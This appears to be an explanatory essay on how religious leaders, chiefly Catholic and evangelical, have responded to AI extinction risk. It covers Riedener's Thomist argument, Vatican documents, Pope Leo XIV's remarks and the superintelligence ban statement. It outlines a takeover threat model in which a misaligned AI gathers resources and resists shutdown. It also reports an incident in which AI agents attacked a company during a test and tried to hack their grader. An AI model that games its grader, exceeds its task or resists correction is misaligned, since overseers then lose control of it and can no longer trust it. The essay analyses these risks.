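# Should religious leaders treat AI extinction risk as a serious concern?

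## What is AI extinction risk, and does faith give reasons to worry about it?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all human beings. People who warn of it mostly have future systems in mind, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, or superintelligence, which would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They usually worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Such a system could be dangerous without any malice. Religious leaders disagree about whether the warning deserves their attention, partly because they judge the technology differently and partly because they hold different beliefs about God's care for the world.

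Misaligned AI could cause extinction if people lost control of it. AI companies already use AI to help build the next generation of AI, and Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that this process could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. If a system far more capable than its makers ended up with an aim they did not intend, it would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more computers, money and influence, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. If it succeeded, people could no longer correct it. They might then die because they stood in its way, or because it used what they need to survive for something else.

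The evidence for these steps is uneven. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, says the agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is evidence about misalignment and growing reach, but the last step, from a crippled internet to the death of everyone, is still supported only by reasoning.

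### From one sentence to a public quarrel

The best-known warning about AI extinction risk is a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and proposes no law, so people who agreed on little else could sign it.

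In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed about the danger. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from existing models low. He did not spell out how the extinction would happen, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

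Days later Amodei called for a slowdown. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with global coordination. He said explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting progress. President Trump responded on 14 September with a series of social media posts calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he argued that only China gains from the campaign against AI, that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs, and that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also likened the warnings to those about climate change.

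Trump's points concern motives and rivalry with China, and are not relevant to Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But Hubinger's figure is one specialist's judgement, and a cleric with no training in the field has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Three things "serious" can mean

A religious leader who "takes the risk seriously" may judge that it is real, teach about it, or support restrictions on AI. People easily move from one of these to the next.

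Believing the risk is real doesn't oblige a religious leader to preach about it or support a law. A rabbi might find Hubinger's estimate credible and still never preach on it, because the congregation has more pressing needs or because the rabbi has no expertise to add. Another leader might teach about the danger, and help people think and pray about it, without endorsing any law. That leader may believe that policy belongs to legislators, or fear that a slowdown would give a worse government the lead. *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026) reports that the pope told reporters the experts' concerns are not "fake news" and asked for dialogue, without mentioning a ban. Leaders who do support restrictions can favor stricter or looser ones. Amodei's plan is much less restrictive than the Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 call to prohibit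 superintelligence until it is judged safe and the public accepts it.

Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still want strict rules on AI because of job loss, surveillance or weapons. In the title of a broadcast segment, the Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler (2023) denied that AI will lead to human extinction but added that people do need protection from themselves. So we can infer little about a leader's view of extinction from their call for regulation.

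### Riedener's argument from Aquinas

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) draws on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas to argue that Christian teaching itself gives a reason to worry about extinction risk. His argument has three premises about why it would be wrong for humanity to cause its own extinction. He treats them as logically independent, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

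**Natural law.** Aquinas held that God's plan is evident in the inclinations God gave to creatures. Human beings are inclined to stay alive, to have and raise children, and to know the truth about God. Individuals may remain celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity destroyed itself, it would permanently fail in that duty and in every other human purpose, since all of them depend on somebody being alive.

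The weak point here is the word "collectively". A handful of companies are building the most advanced AI, and most of the people who would die have no say in it. Riedener assumes that humanity can act, and fail, as a single agent, and grants that this is disputable. Without that assumption, the builders would still be at fault under the premise, but it is harder to call the outcome a failure of the whole species. Riedener also acknowledges that Christians have not always prized procreation. Saint Paul, for example, seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate.

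**Humility.** Aquinas calls pride "the most grievous of sins" and describes the proud person as one who "aims higher than he is". Riedener argues that if people died out through a technology they could not control, they would have overrated their own mastery. In doing so, they would have decided the fate of perhaps millions of billions of future people, though decisions over life and death belong to God.

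An accident, however, is not obviously a decision. Riedener answers that Aquinas holds a person who kills unintentionally, without taking "due care", to be "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". This establishes guilt, but it is less clear that it establishes pride rather than ordinary negligence, and Riedener says that step is a personal reading of Aquinas.

**The value of humanity.** Human beings are the only bodily creatures that can know God, and Aquinas locates the image of God in this capacity. A world without humans would have lost its most valuable part. Riedener contrasts this with standard utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. On that view, a planet of flourishing societies and a planet with one contented lizard differ in value only in degree.

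This premise is harder to apply to AI than to other extinction risks. Riedener limits the argument to extinction that comes before any non-human intelligence supersedes humanity, and leaves other cases for another occasion. A superintelligence that killed everyone and continued to exist would arguably be one of those cases. The premises about natural law and humility would still apply fairly easily, since the species would have ended and its makers would have overreached. The premise about value would apply only if a machine cannot bear the image of God. Many Christians would say it cannot, but the argument then needs that claim as an extra premise.

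Riedener uses the doctrine of double effect to argue that because extinction would be terrible, we must act to prevent it. This doctrine, which comes from Aquinas, says that one may sometimes cause a foreseen harm while intending a good, if the harm is proportionate to the good and necessary for it. Riedener thinks reckless development fails both conditions, because research and safety policy would lower the risk while giving up little of the benefit. That empirical claim is contestable for AI. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people will also die because of delay, and a defender of Riedener has to show that the delay is short or the danger large.

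Riedener concludes that avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill, so a society cannot fulfil it by giving more to the poor. Under the same framework, it is also wrong to lie, steal or kill to reduce the risk.

### Would God allow it?

Many believers will object that God governs history and so will not let humanity end in a laboratory accident. Christians make this appeal to providence in several ways. *Does God Place Limits on Artificial Intelligence?*, by a Latter-day Saint writer at Patheos, holds that people committed to God's eternal plan "have no need to worry" about what becomes of AI. The Christian question-and-answer site Got Questions says that the future God describes in prophecy "does not seem to include any kind of technological singularity", meaning a runaway leap in machine capability. The theologian and ethicist Dominic Roser, whose view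 Riedener discusses, suggests more modestly that Christianity warrants giving up some control.

The sharpest version of the argument that Christianity rules out human extinction comes from a former Catholic, commenting on *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, an essay by a Catholic priest studying for a doctorate at Durham University. The commenter points to the creeds, which teach that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. If there must be living people to judge, humanity cannot have died out beforehand. On this view, a Christian who accepts that extinction is possible has given up a belief close to the centre of the faith. The essay itself notes that Aquinas thought a cosmos without humanity an impossible supposition, which makes his work an awkward basis for a case about extinction.

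Even if the argument from the creeds is sound, it shows only that some people will be alive at the end, which is compatible with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. A believer who is certain that God will preserve a remnant therefore has almost as much reason to fear an uncontrolled AI as anyone else.

The priest also questions whether the end has a fixed date and, drawing on the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and colleagues, argues that the timing depends partly on what people do. Early Christians seem to have thought something similar. Tertullian, for example, wrote of praying for "the delay of the final consummation". The priest contends that nothing in that tradition promises that Christ would return in time to rescue humanity from a disaster of its own making. A writer for Premier Christianity likewise thinks God may well be "capable of letting humanity, in its free will, destroy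 itself".

Riedener replies that Christians believe God governs what happens on the roads, yet they still check their brakes. Belief in providence may console people after a disaster, but it doesn't justify carelessness beforehand. God's promise to Noah rules out only another flood that destroys all life, not other causes, and the Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for battle shortly before earth and heaven pass away. Riedener also finds Roser's partial renunciation of control unstable, since God's existence should either leave ordinary caution in place or remove the need for it. That objection seems too quick, because a person can take every reasonable precaution and then stop worrying, which may be all Roser's suggestion needs to mean.

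Nuclear weapons, which gave humanity its first plausible means of destroying itself, are the nearest precedent. Pope John XXIII called for a ban on them in 1963, and the Catholic bishops of the United States devoted a long pastoral letter to nuclear war and peace in 1983, rather than leaving the matter to God. Christians can likewise be confident about how history will end and still treat the risks of AI as urgent. In a *Providence* magazine essay reprinted in Kritik Bakis' *Who's Afraid of the Anti-God?* (2025), the writer is sure that Christ will return however clever AI becomes, but also insists that leaders "must act boldly to mitigate the risks".

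Judaism and Islam face a similar tension. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes the Jewish hope for a Messianic Age in which all humanity unites in worship and peace, which presupposes that humanity survives. Yet the rabbis of the Talmud taught that nobody should stand in a dangerous place counting on a miracle, and the Mishnah, the older law code at the Talmud's core, compares destroying one life to destroying a whole world. In a well-known Islamic tradition, a man asks Muhammad whether to tie up a camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God. None of these texts is about extinction, but they support the same combination of trust in God and precaution.

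### The bishop who says 1%

Suppose a bishop thinks Hubinger is far too gloomy and puts the chance of extinction at only 1%. The expected number of deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by that probability. With about 8 billion people alive, it comes to 80 million, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The bishop thinks there is a 99% chance that AI kills no one in this way and a 1% chance that it kills everyone, so the figure is not a prediction that 80 million people will die. The calculation is meant to show how much a small probability can matter. A policy that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation.

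The stakes of extinction become much larger if we count future generations. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with 100 million billion people still to live. Raising the odds of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a billion lives, and a utilitarian would have to put it ahead of almost any work for people who are suffering now.

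Some religious ethics rejects this way of reckoning, in which only the total counts. One objection is that it could make killing an innocent scientist a duty if that lowered the risk. Another is based on love of neighbour. Aquinas thought we owe more charity to those closest to us, and Riedener suspects that Christian charity has more to do with making people happy than with bringing more happy people into existence. On this view, what matters is whether anyone is exposing others to grave danger carelessly and needlessly. A driver who speeds through a crosswalk to reach a meeting on time does wrong even if nobody is hit.

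This changes the bishop's question more than the answer, because the bishop now has to ask whether the companies building these systems have taken the care that such a danger demands, and no longer needs the 80 million figure. Probability still matters, though. Aquinas wrote that harmful consequences which follow "by accident and seldom" do not make an act worse, and a strict Thomist might put a 1% risk in that category. Riedener thinks Aquinas was wrong here, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill a passer-by only 5% of the time, and proposes to repair the doctrine with expected value or something close to it. So anyone who takes the religious alternative still has to decide how small a chance of killing everyone is small enough to ignore. Riedener's argument also concerns what humanity must do together, and does not settle what the bishop or any other individual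 owes.

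## What has the Vatican said about the danger to human survival?

Catholic bishops can draw on guidance about AI that the Vatican has been publishing since 2020. Most of it deals with discrimination, privacy, work and war. In a January 2025 teaching document, the Vatican acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Pope Leo XIV left the subject out of his May 2026 encyclical on AI but spoke about it to reporters in September.

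### The Rome Call and Pope Francis

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed at the start, and Cisco signed in 2024. The signers endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under these principles, for example, people should be able to find out how a system reached a decision about them, and a human being should be responsible for that decision.

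Muslim and Jewish leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican in January 2023, among them Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Buddhist leaders and others from Eastern religions signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. The signings show broad agreement that AI needs ethical limits, but not what the signers think of AI extinction risk, because the text never mentions extinction. A system that escaped its makers' control would violate the Call's principles of reliability and security, but those principles don't help in deciding whether to build a system that might escape.

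In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis wrote that some modern technologies may put human survival at risk, but he did not describe how AI might do so. In the same message, he asked governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. That June he urged G7 leaders to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and to ban their use. He said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." He objected that a machine cannot make a moral judgement about killing, which would apply even if such weapons never killed more than one person at a time.

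### *Antiqua et Nova*: a danger that begins with weapons

The first detailed treatment came in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Francis's approval. Paragraph 101 calls it "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, it says, some AI researchers see an "existential risk" in technology that could "threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". The Vatican's own judgement is that this danger "demands serious attention".

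The Vatican's paragraph combines the risk from weapons with the risk from AI acting on its own. It belongs to a section on warfare and begins with autonomous weapons, but the researchers it cites fear what the technology itself might do, whatever its commanders intend. It doesn't describe the possibility that worries Hubinger and Amodei, that an AI system built for ordinary commercial work could acquire a harmful aim and gather power. That could still happen if governments banned every autonomous weapon.

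In paragraph 102, the Vatican then says that the "theoretical risks" deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people will misuse AI. Its reason is that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, whereas past atrocities show what people do with power. Ranking dangers by past experience is sensible when they recur, but it works less well for extinction, which can have no precedent in human history and would leave nobody to learn from it.

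The note also mentions AGI in paragraphs 9 and 104, but neither paragraph connects it with the existential risk discussed in paragraph 101. Paragraph 9 says many researchers hope to build AGI and reports the fear that such systems could "one day eclipse the human person". Paragraph 104 calls AGI "hypothetical", observes that humanity is increasingly handing control of the world's resources to machines, and then discusses the temptation to look to AI for what only God can give.

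### Benanti's algorethics

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University and advised Francis on AI, has spoken about superintelligence more directly. He is best known for "algorethics", his word for putting moral principles into a form engineers can build into software. He has proposed designing machines to stop and ask a person when they can't be sure they are protecting what people value. Some AI safety researchers have suggested much the same, since a machine that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. It is difficult to preserve that uncertainty in a system far more capable than its makers, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests that nobody should count on succeeding.

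Benanti has also warned that "the development of superintelligence cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight", quoted in Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026). In October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which goes beyond oversight and calls for a conditional ban. His signature is evidence that a priest close to the Vatican's work on AI finds the danger credible, but he signed as an individual and did not commit the pope or the Holy See to a prohibition.

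### What Leo put into *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and founded modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV presented the new encyclical in person on 25 May, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. An encyclical ranks above a doctrinal note, so people who wanted the Church to confront AI extinction risk had high hopes for it.

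In paragraph 98, Pope Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and that even the people who design these systems understand them only in part. He describes AI as more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework within which the intelligence "grows", and he says that its internal workings remain largely unknown. This lack of understanding is one of the main reasons researchers worry about misalignment, because a company that does not know how a system works internally cannot be confident about what the system will pursue.

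Leo also calls for AI to be "disarmed" and criticises the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" in pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance. In paragraph 107 he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". This was four months before Amodei called for a slowdown, and Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, notes that the pope was discussing a pause long before the September uproar. Unlike Amodei, Leo wanted to slow down so that communities would have time to ask questions and take part in decisions. But a slower race would also give safety researchers more time.

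The same paragraph shows how far Leo was from the extinction debate. He argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if only "a few" decide what counts as moral, because whoever controls AI could then impose a private moral vision on everyone else. This concern about power would remain serious even if every technical problem were solved. But he assumes that the few would succeed in giving AI the morality they chose. People who fear misalignment doubt that they would, however admirable the values or wide the public consultation behind them.

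### The critics and their answer

Leo's encyclical doesn't discuss AGI or the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence might wipe out humanity. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström welcomes much of the text, including paragraphs 98 and 107, and hopes the Church will join a broad alliance against reckless AI companies. But he finds the omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document about the risks of advanced AI. He argues that Leo implies extinction is too remote or speculative to deserve serious attention by leaving it out.

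Shakeel Hashim, writing in the AI newsletter Transformer, thinks the whole document suffers from a failure to imagine how much AI could change the world. Its attention to biased algorithms, water use and control over data reminds him of an AI ethics paper from 2022. For example, Leo recommends retraining for people who lose their jobs. Hashim argues that this can help when their number is modest, but would do little if AI replaced workers on the scale that AI companies hope for. He adds that the Vatican had already done better in *Antiqua et Nova*, which covered both AGI and catastrophic risk.

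In *RTMH*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces the problem to Leo's claim that AI systems don't understand anything. He argues that once Leo had decided AI is and always will be a tool, Leo had no need to discuss existential risk and could keep to dangers that Mowshowitz considers relatively mundane.

Leo's defenders can reasonably answer, drawing mostly on paragraph 98, that Catholics still read *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years. If Leo had built his encyclical around forecasts of AGI and they had failed, the rest of his teaching might have looked foolish too. Principles about dignity, work and the concentration of power will apply however the technology develops. A reader commenting on Hashim's article similarly argues that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that warnings many people find hyperbolic could backfire.

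This answer explains why Leo might have avoided predictions, but not why he avoided the subject. He could have written that if people ever become able to build machines beyond their control, they must not do so until they know how to keep them safe. That statement requires no forecast and would not go out of date. Elsewhere Leo did write about things that will change as quickly as anything else in the industry, such as the energy and water that data centres consume. Uncertainty about the pace of progress is also at least as good a reason to prepare for rapid progress as to say nothing about it.

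A better defence is that Leo omitted AI extinction risk but never denied it in writing, and he didn't withdraw paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova*. A Catholic who worries about extinction contradicts nothing in the encyclical, but will find little in it to quote.

### Paragraph 99: inner life and capability

Häggström thinks Leo's view of AI may explain why he left extinction out. In paragraph 99, the pope warns against equating AI with human intelligence. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions" of it, have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no moral conscience. He adds that they "do not understand what they produce" and that what we call their learning is a form of "statistical adaptation". Häggström calls this "intelligence denial" and thinks that someone who holds it could easily assume that AI will never be capable enough to challenge humanity's position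 on earth. He also sees a tension with paragraph 98, in which Leo admits that nobody really knows what goes on inside these systems.

If the internal workings of AI are largely unknown, it is hard to see how anyone can be so sure what they lack. Leo could reply that his confidence rests on theology, since Catholics hold that understanding belongs to a being with a soul, and inspecting a computer would not reveal one. Häggström thinks this view is mistaken but grants that it is coherent.

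But his explanation for the omission doesn't distinguish between two things that paragraph 99 allows us to separate: inner life, meaning whether a system feels, understands or has a conscience, and capability, meaning what it can get done. A chess program doesn't want to win or know what a king is, but it still beats every human player. The argument for AI extinction risk depends only on a system being good at finding actions that lead to an outcome its makers didn't intend, whether or not it experiences anything. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July may have had no inner life, but the company still had to deal with the attack.

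Leo says almost nothing in paragraph 99 that would limit what AI systems can do. He grants that they often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity, and that their statistical adaptation "can be very effective". He does say that their power "remains entirely tied to data processing", but breaking into a computer network is data processing, and so is writing a message that persuades an engineer to hand over a password. His phrase about understanding comes closest to setting a limit. If running a laboratory or planning a war required understanding in Leo's sense, a machine that lacked it could never be very dangerous. Leo doesn't make that argument, and the chess program shows that it would need a good deal of support.

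*Antiqua et Nova* is further evidence that people can deny that machines think without being complacent about existential risk. In paragraph 12 the Vatican denied that AI has the ability to think, and in a footnote it added that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would remain merely "functional". The same document nonetheless acknowledged the existential risk. Disbelief in machine minds could even increase concern, since people who lose control of a powerful system with no conscience cannot appeal to its mercy.

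Häggström offers his theory only as the best available clue to Leo's state of mind in May, and it may still be right. Mowshowitz is also right that the encyclical makes the mistake easy to make. Leo devotes a long paragraph to what AI lacks but never adds that something without a mind can be deadly, so many readers will be reassured about a danger he didn't discuss.

### The gathering at Castel Gandolfo

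Two months later the Vatican hosted a meeting mainly about human survival, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats and religious leaders, met in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that *Magnifica Humanitas* inspired the event. But the antinuclear physicians' organisation IPPNW and a group of laureates started it, and the Vatican provided the venue, according to *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026).

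The participants were mostly concerned with the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organisation that helped to run the meeting, describes this combination as a source of "new existential risks" in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). The participants' declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), recalls that the world once missed a chance to avoid living in permanent fear of nuclear weapons. Adibuah (2026), in *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*, quotes the declaration's appeal to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". The signers' practical demand is narrower. According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, they want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear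 weapons operations.

Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome on the pope's behalf, spoke when the participants presented the declaration at Rome's city hall. He insisted that no machine, algorithm or autonomous system may take decisions on which humanity's survival depends, according to *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress. This extends Francis's rule about killing one person to the killing of everyone. Like Francis, Reina was addressing the people who might hand such decisions to a machine. A rule about delegation would not prevent a system from taking such decisions without permission. The declaration itself belongs to the participants and is not Church teaching.

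### Leo on the plane from Metz

By late September, with Hubinger's estimate and Trump's "hoax" posts in the news, reporters were asking the pope directly about extinction. Headlines had already claimed more than he had said. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026), published on 24 September, lists the dangers as autonomous warfare and unbridled automation. The next day, in France, Leo spoke of a "paradise of machines" and an urgent need to teach ethical discernment, according to CNA's *Pope Leo warns that AI is creating 'paradise of machines'* (2026).

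On 28 September, on the flight home from Metz, a journalist asked Pope Leo whether he worried that AI could cause a catastrophe or even wipe out humanity. Leo answered that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but said the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously". He rejected the idea that they were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) described this as an apparent rebuke of Trump. Leo also said that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI, while opposing limits and government regulation.

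In ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), Pope Leo says that closing our eyes and saying "it's not going to happen" is "probably not the most responsible way" to proceed. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to meet and look at what is happening now and "what could be down the road". His concern with future dangers goes beyond the encyclical, where he had kept mainly to dangers already in view.

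Leo then mentioned that the Vatican has set up its own commission on AI, and that people in many fields had been in touch since *Magnifica Humanitas* came out. Mares quotes him as saying this work aims to keep AI from reaching a stage at which it "could destroy humanity" or shut people out of the conversation. Taken literally, this would mean keeping AI from ever acquiring the power to destroy humanity, which is more demanding than asking companies to use that power well. But the means he named were dialogue, study and investigation, and he was speaking off the cuff on a plane, where a pope's answers carry far less authority than an encyclical. His answers do show that, by September at least, he didn't think a machine without a soul must be harmless.

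He was more general on 2 December, when he received Nobel Peace laureates who had come to Rome for a summit on AI and peace. His address, *Partecipanti al Summit dei Premi Nobel per la Pace (2 dicembre 2026)* (Leo XIV, 2026), repeats the encyclical's description of AI as a valuable aid that requires attention, and asks the laureates to help keep it from becoming an instrument of division, domination or violence. It doesn't mention extinction, but a speaker at the summit had done so the day before. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument of peace'* reports that Joseph Gerson, co-president of the International Peace Bureau, cited experts who put the risk of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%. Gerson mainly feared that nuclear powers would use AI in their military operations and blunder into a war that killed everyone, and he praised *Magnifica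 Humanitas* as perhaps the most valuable warning available.

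## Which religious leaders back a ban on superintelligence, and do believers share their concern?

Popes Francis and Leo asked for treaties, dialogue and a slower pace, but neither called for a ban on superintelligence. Some clergy have signed a call for one. The best known are American evangelicals, who mostly argue that nobody could control such a machine. The main Southern Baptist texts on AI don't mention superintelligence, and the pollsters who study churchgoers have asked about other worries.

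### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement, which now has more than 71,000 signers, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

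Because both conditions must hold, the ban would still cover a safe superintelligence that the public didn't want, and a popular one that scientists thought unsafe. The signers don't say who would judge whether scientists agree, how low the risk must be to count as safe, or how anyone would enforce the ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that its developers say could cause extinction. That describes the first condition well, but the second would require public consent even if there were no risk.

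The preamble lists several concerns, starting with economic obsolescence, then including the loss of freedom, dignity and control, and ending with extinction. People can sign because of any of these, so a signature alone doesn't show that someone believes in AI extinction risk. Signatories' own explanations are better evidence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes two evangelical leaders on why they signed.

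Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, wants AI tools that help cure diseases, but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". He calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and "completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, fears that an AI race without "morally informed parameters" would undermine the technology's potential to relieve suffering, and he warns against rushing to build machines "we cannot control".

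Both arguments rest on loss of control. Neither man mentions extinction, although Moore's "unacceptably dangerous" could easily include it, and Kim says more about the benefits that people might lose. Moore's word "immoral" is harder to interpret. If he means that making such a machine is wrong in itself, he should want a permanent ban, because scientific agreement about its safety wouldn't make it right. If he means that it is wrong because it is dangerous, the Statement's conditions make sense.

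His claim that superintelligence is unnecessary may matter more, because Riedener's argument from double effect depends partly on whether the risk is necessary. If ordinary AI tools can cure the diseases, nobody needs to take the larger risk. But his claim is as much a prediction about medicine as a moral judgement, and people who expect the most capable systems to produce the biggest cures will reject it.

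Moore's politics also make his signature notable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes him as one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, and reports that the head of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. Moore had little to gain in Washington by signing, which makes it more likely that his support for the ban was sincere.

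Hardin names only one other religious figure, Benanti, and no rabbi, imam or Buddhist teacher, though the announcement covers only a few of the hundreds of initial signers. Clearer evidence of Jewish support comes from Rome, where Jewish and Christian leaders signed a joint statement on AI the day after the release. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Moore and Kim among the signers, along with Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish media project 18Forty, Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute and Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. They called it a "collective moral red line" not to develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public.

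The signers in Rome relied more on human dignity. They began from the belief that God made all people in his image and gave them responsibility for the world, and they refused to "idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". They concluded, "Only by remaining a tool for humans can AI truly serve humanity." This argument is about the proper place of machines, so it would hold even if a superintelligence governed people kindly and killed nobody.

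Kristine Torjesen, who signed for the Christian science organisation BioLogos, gave reasons even less related to extinction. She cited the command to love one's neighbour, then wrote about the near-term harms of biased chatbots, facial recognition that helps governments persecute minorities, and autonomous weapons.

### From winning the race to banning its prize

On 21 May 2025, five months before the Statement, Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, published an open letter asking Trump for something much milder. Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders who backed it. Others later signed the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), whose signers include Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God in the United States.

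They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, including people of faith, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for a ban, or even a pause. They wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", and wrote of the AI race, "There is no alternative. We must win." But they did oppose uncontrollable smarter-than-human machines, and Moore repeated that objection in almost the same words in October.

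The letter to Trump comes closer to discussing extinction than either man's later explanation for signing the Statement. It cites hundreds of researchers and industry leaders who had warned of "massive human suffering", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called it plausible that AI ends the world. It uses these warnings to show why the subject deserves a president's attention, then bases its own advice on control, work and wisdom.

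Moore's two positions are compatible if America can win the race with tools that people control, but they conflict if winning means building superintelligence. Perrigo, in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*, reports that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to AGI. A president who sees the race that way can quote the letter's demand for victory and ignore its exception.

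In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote to the armed services committees of Congress about military AI. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, concerned autonomous weapons rather than superintelligence. The leaders wrote that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine", according to Axios (2026), and complained that a defence secretary could change the Pentagon's current rules without asking Congress.

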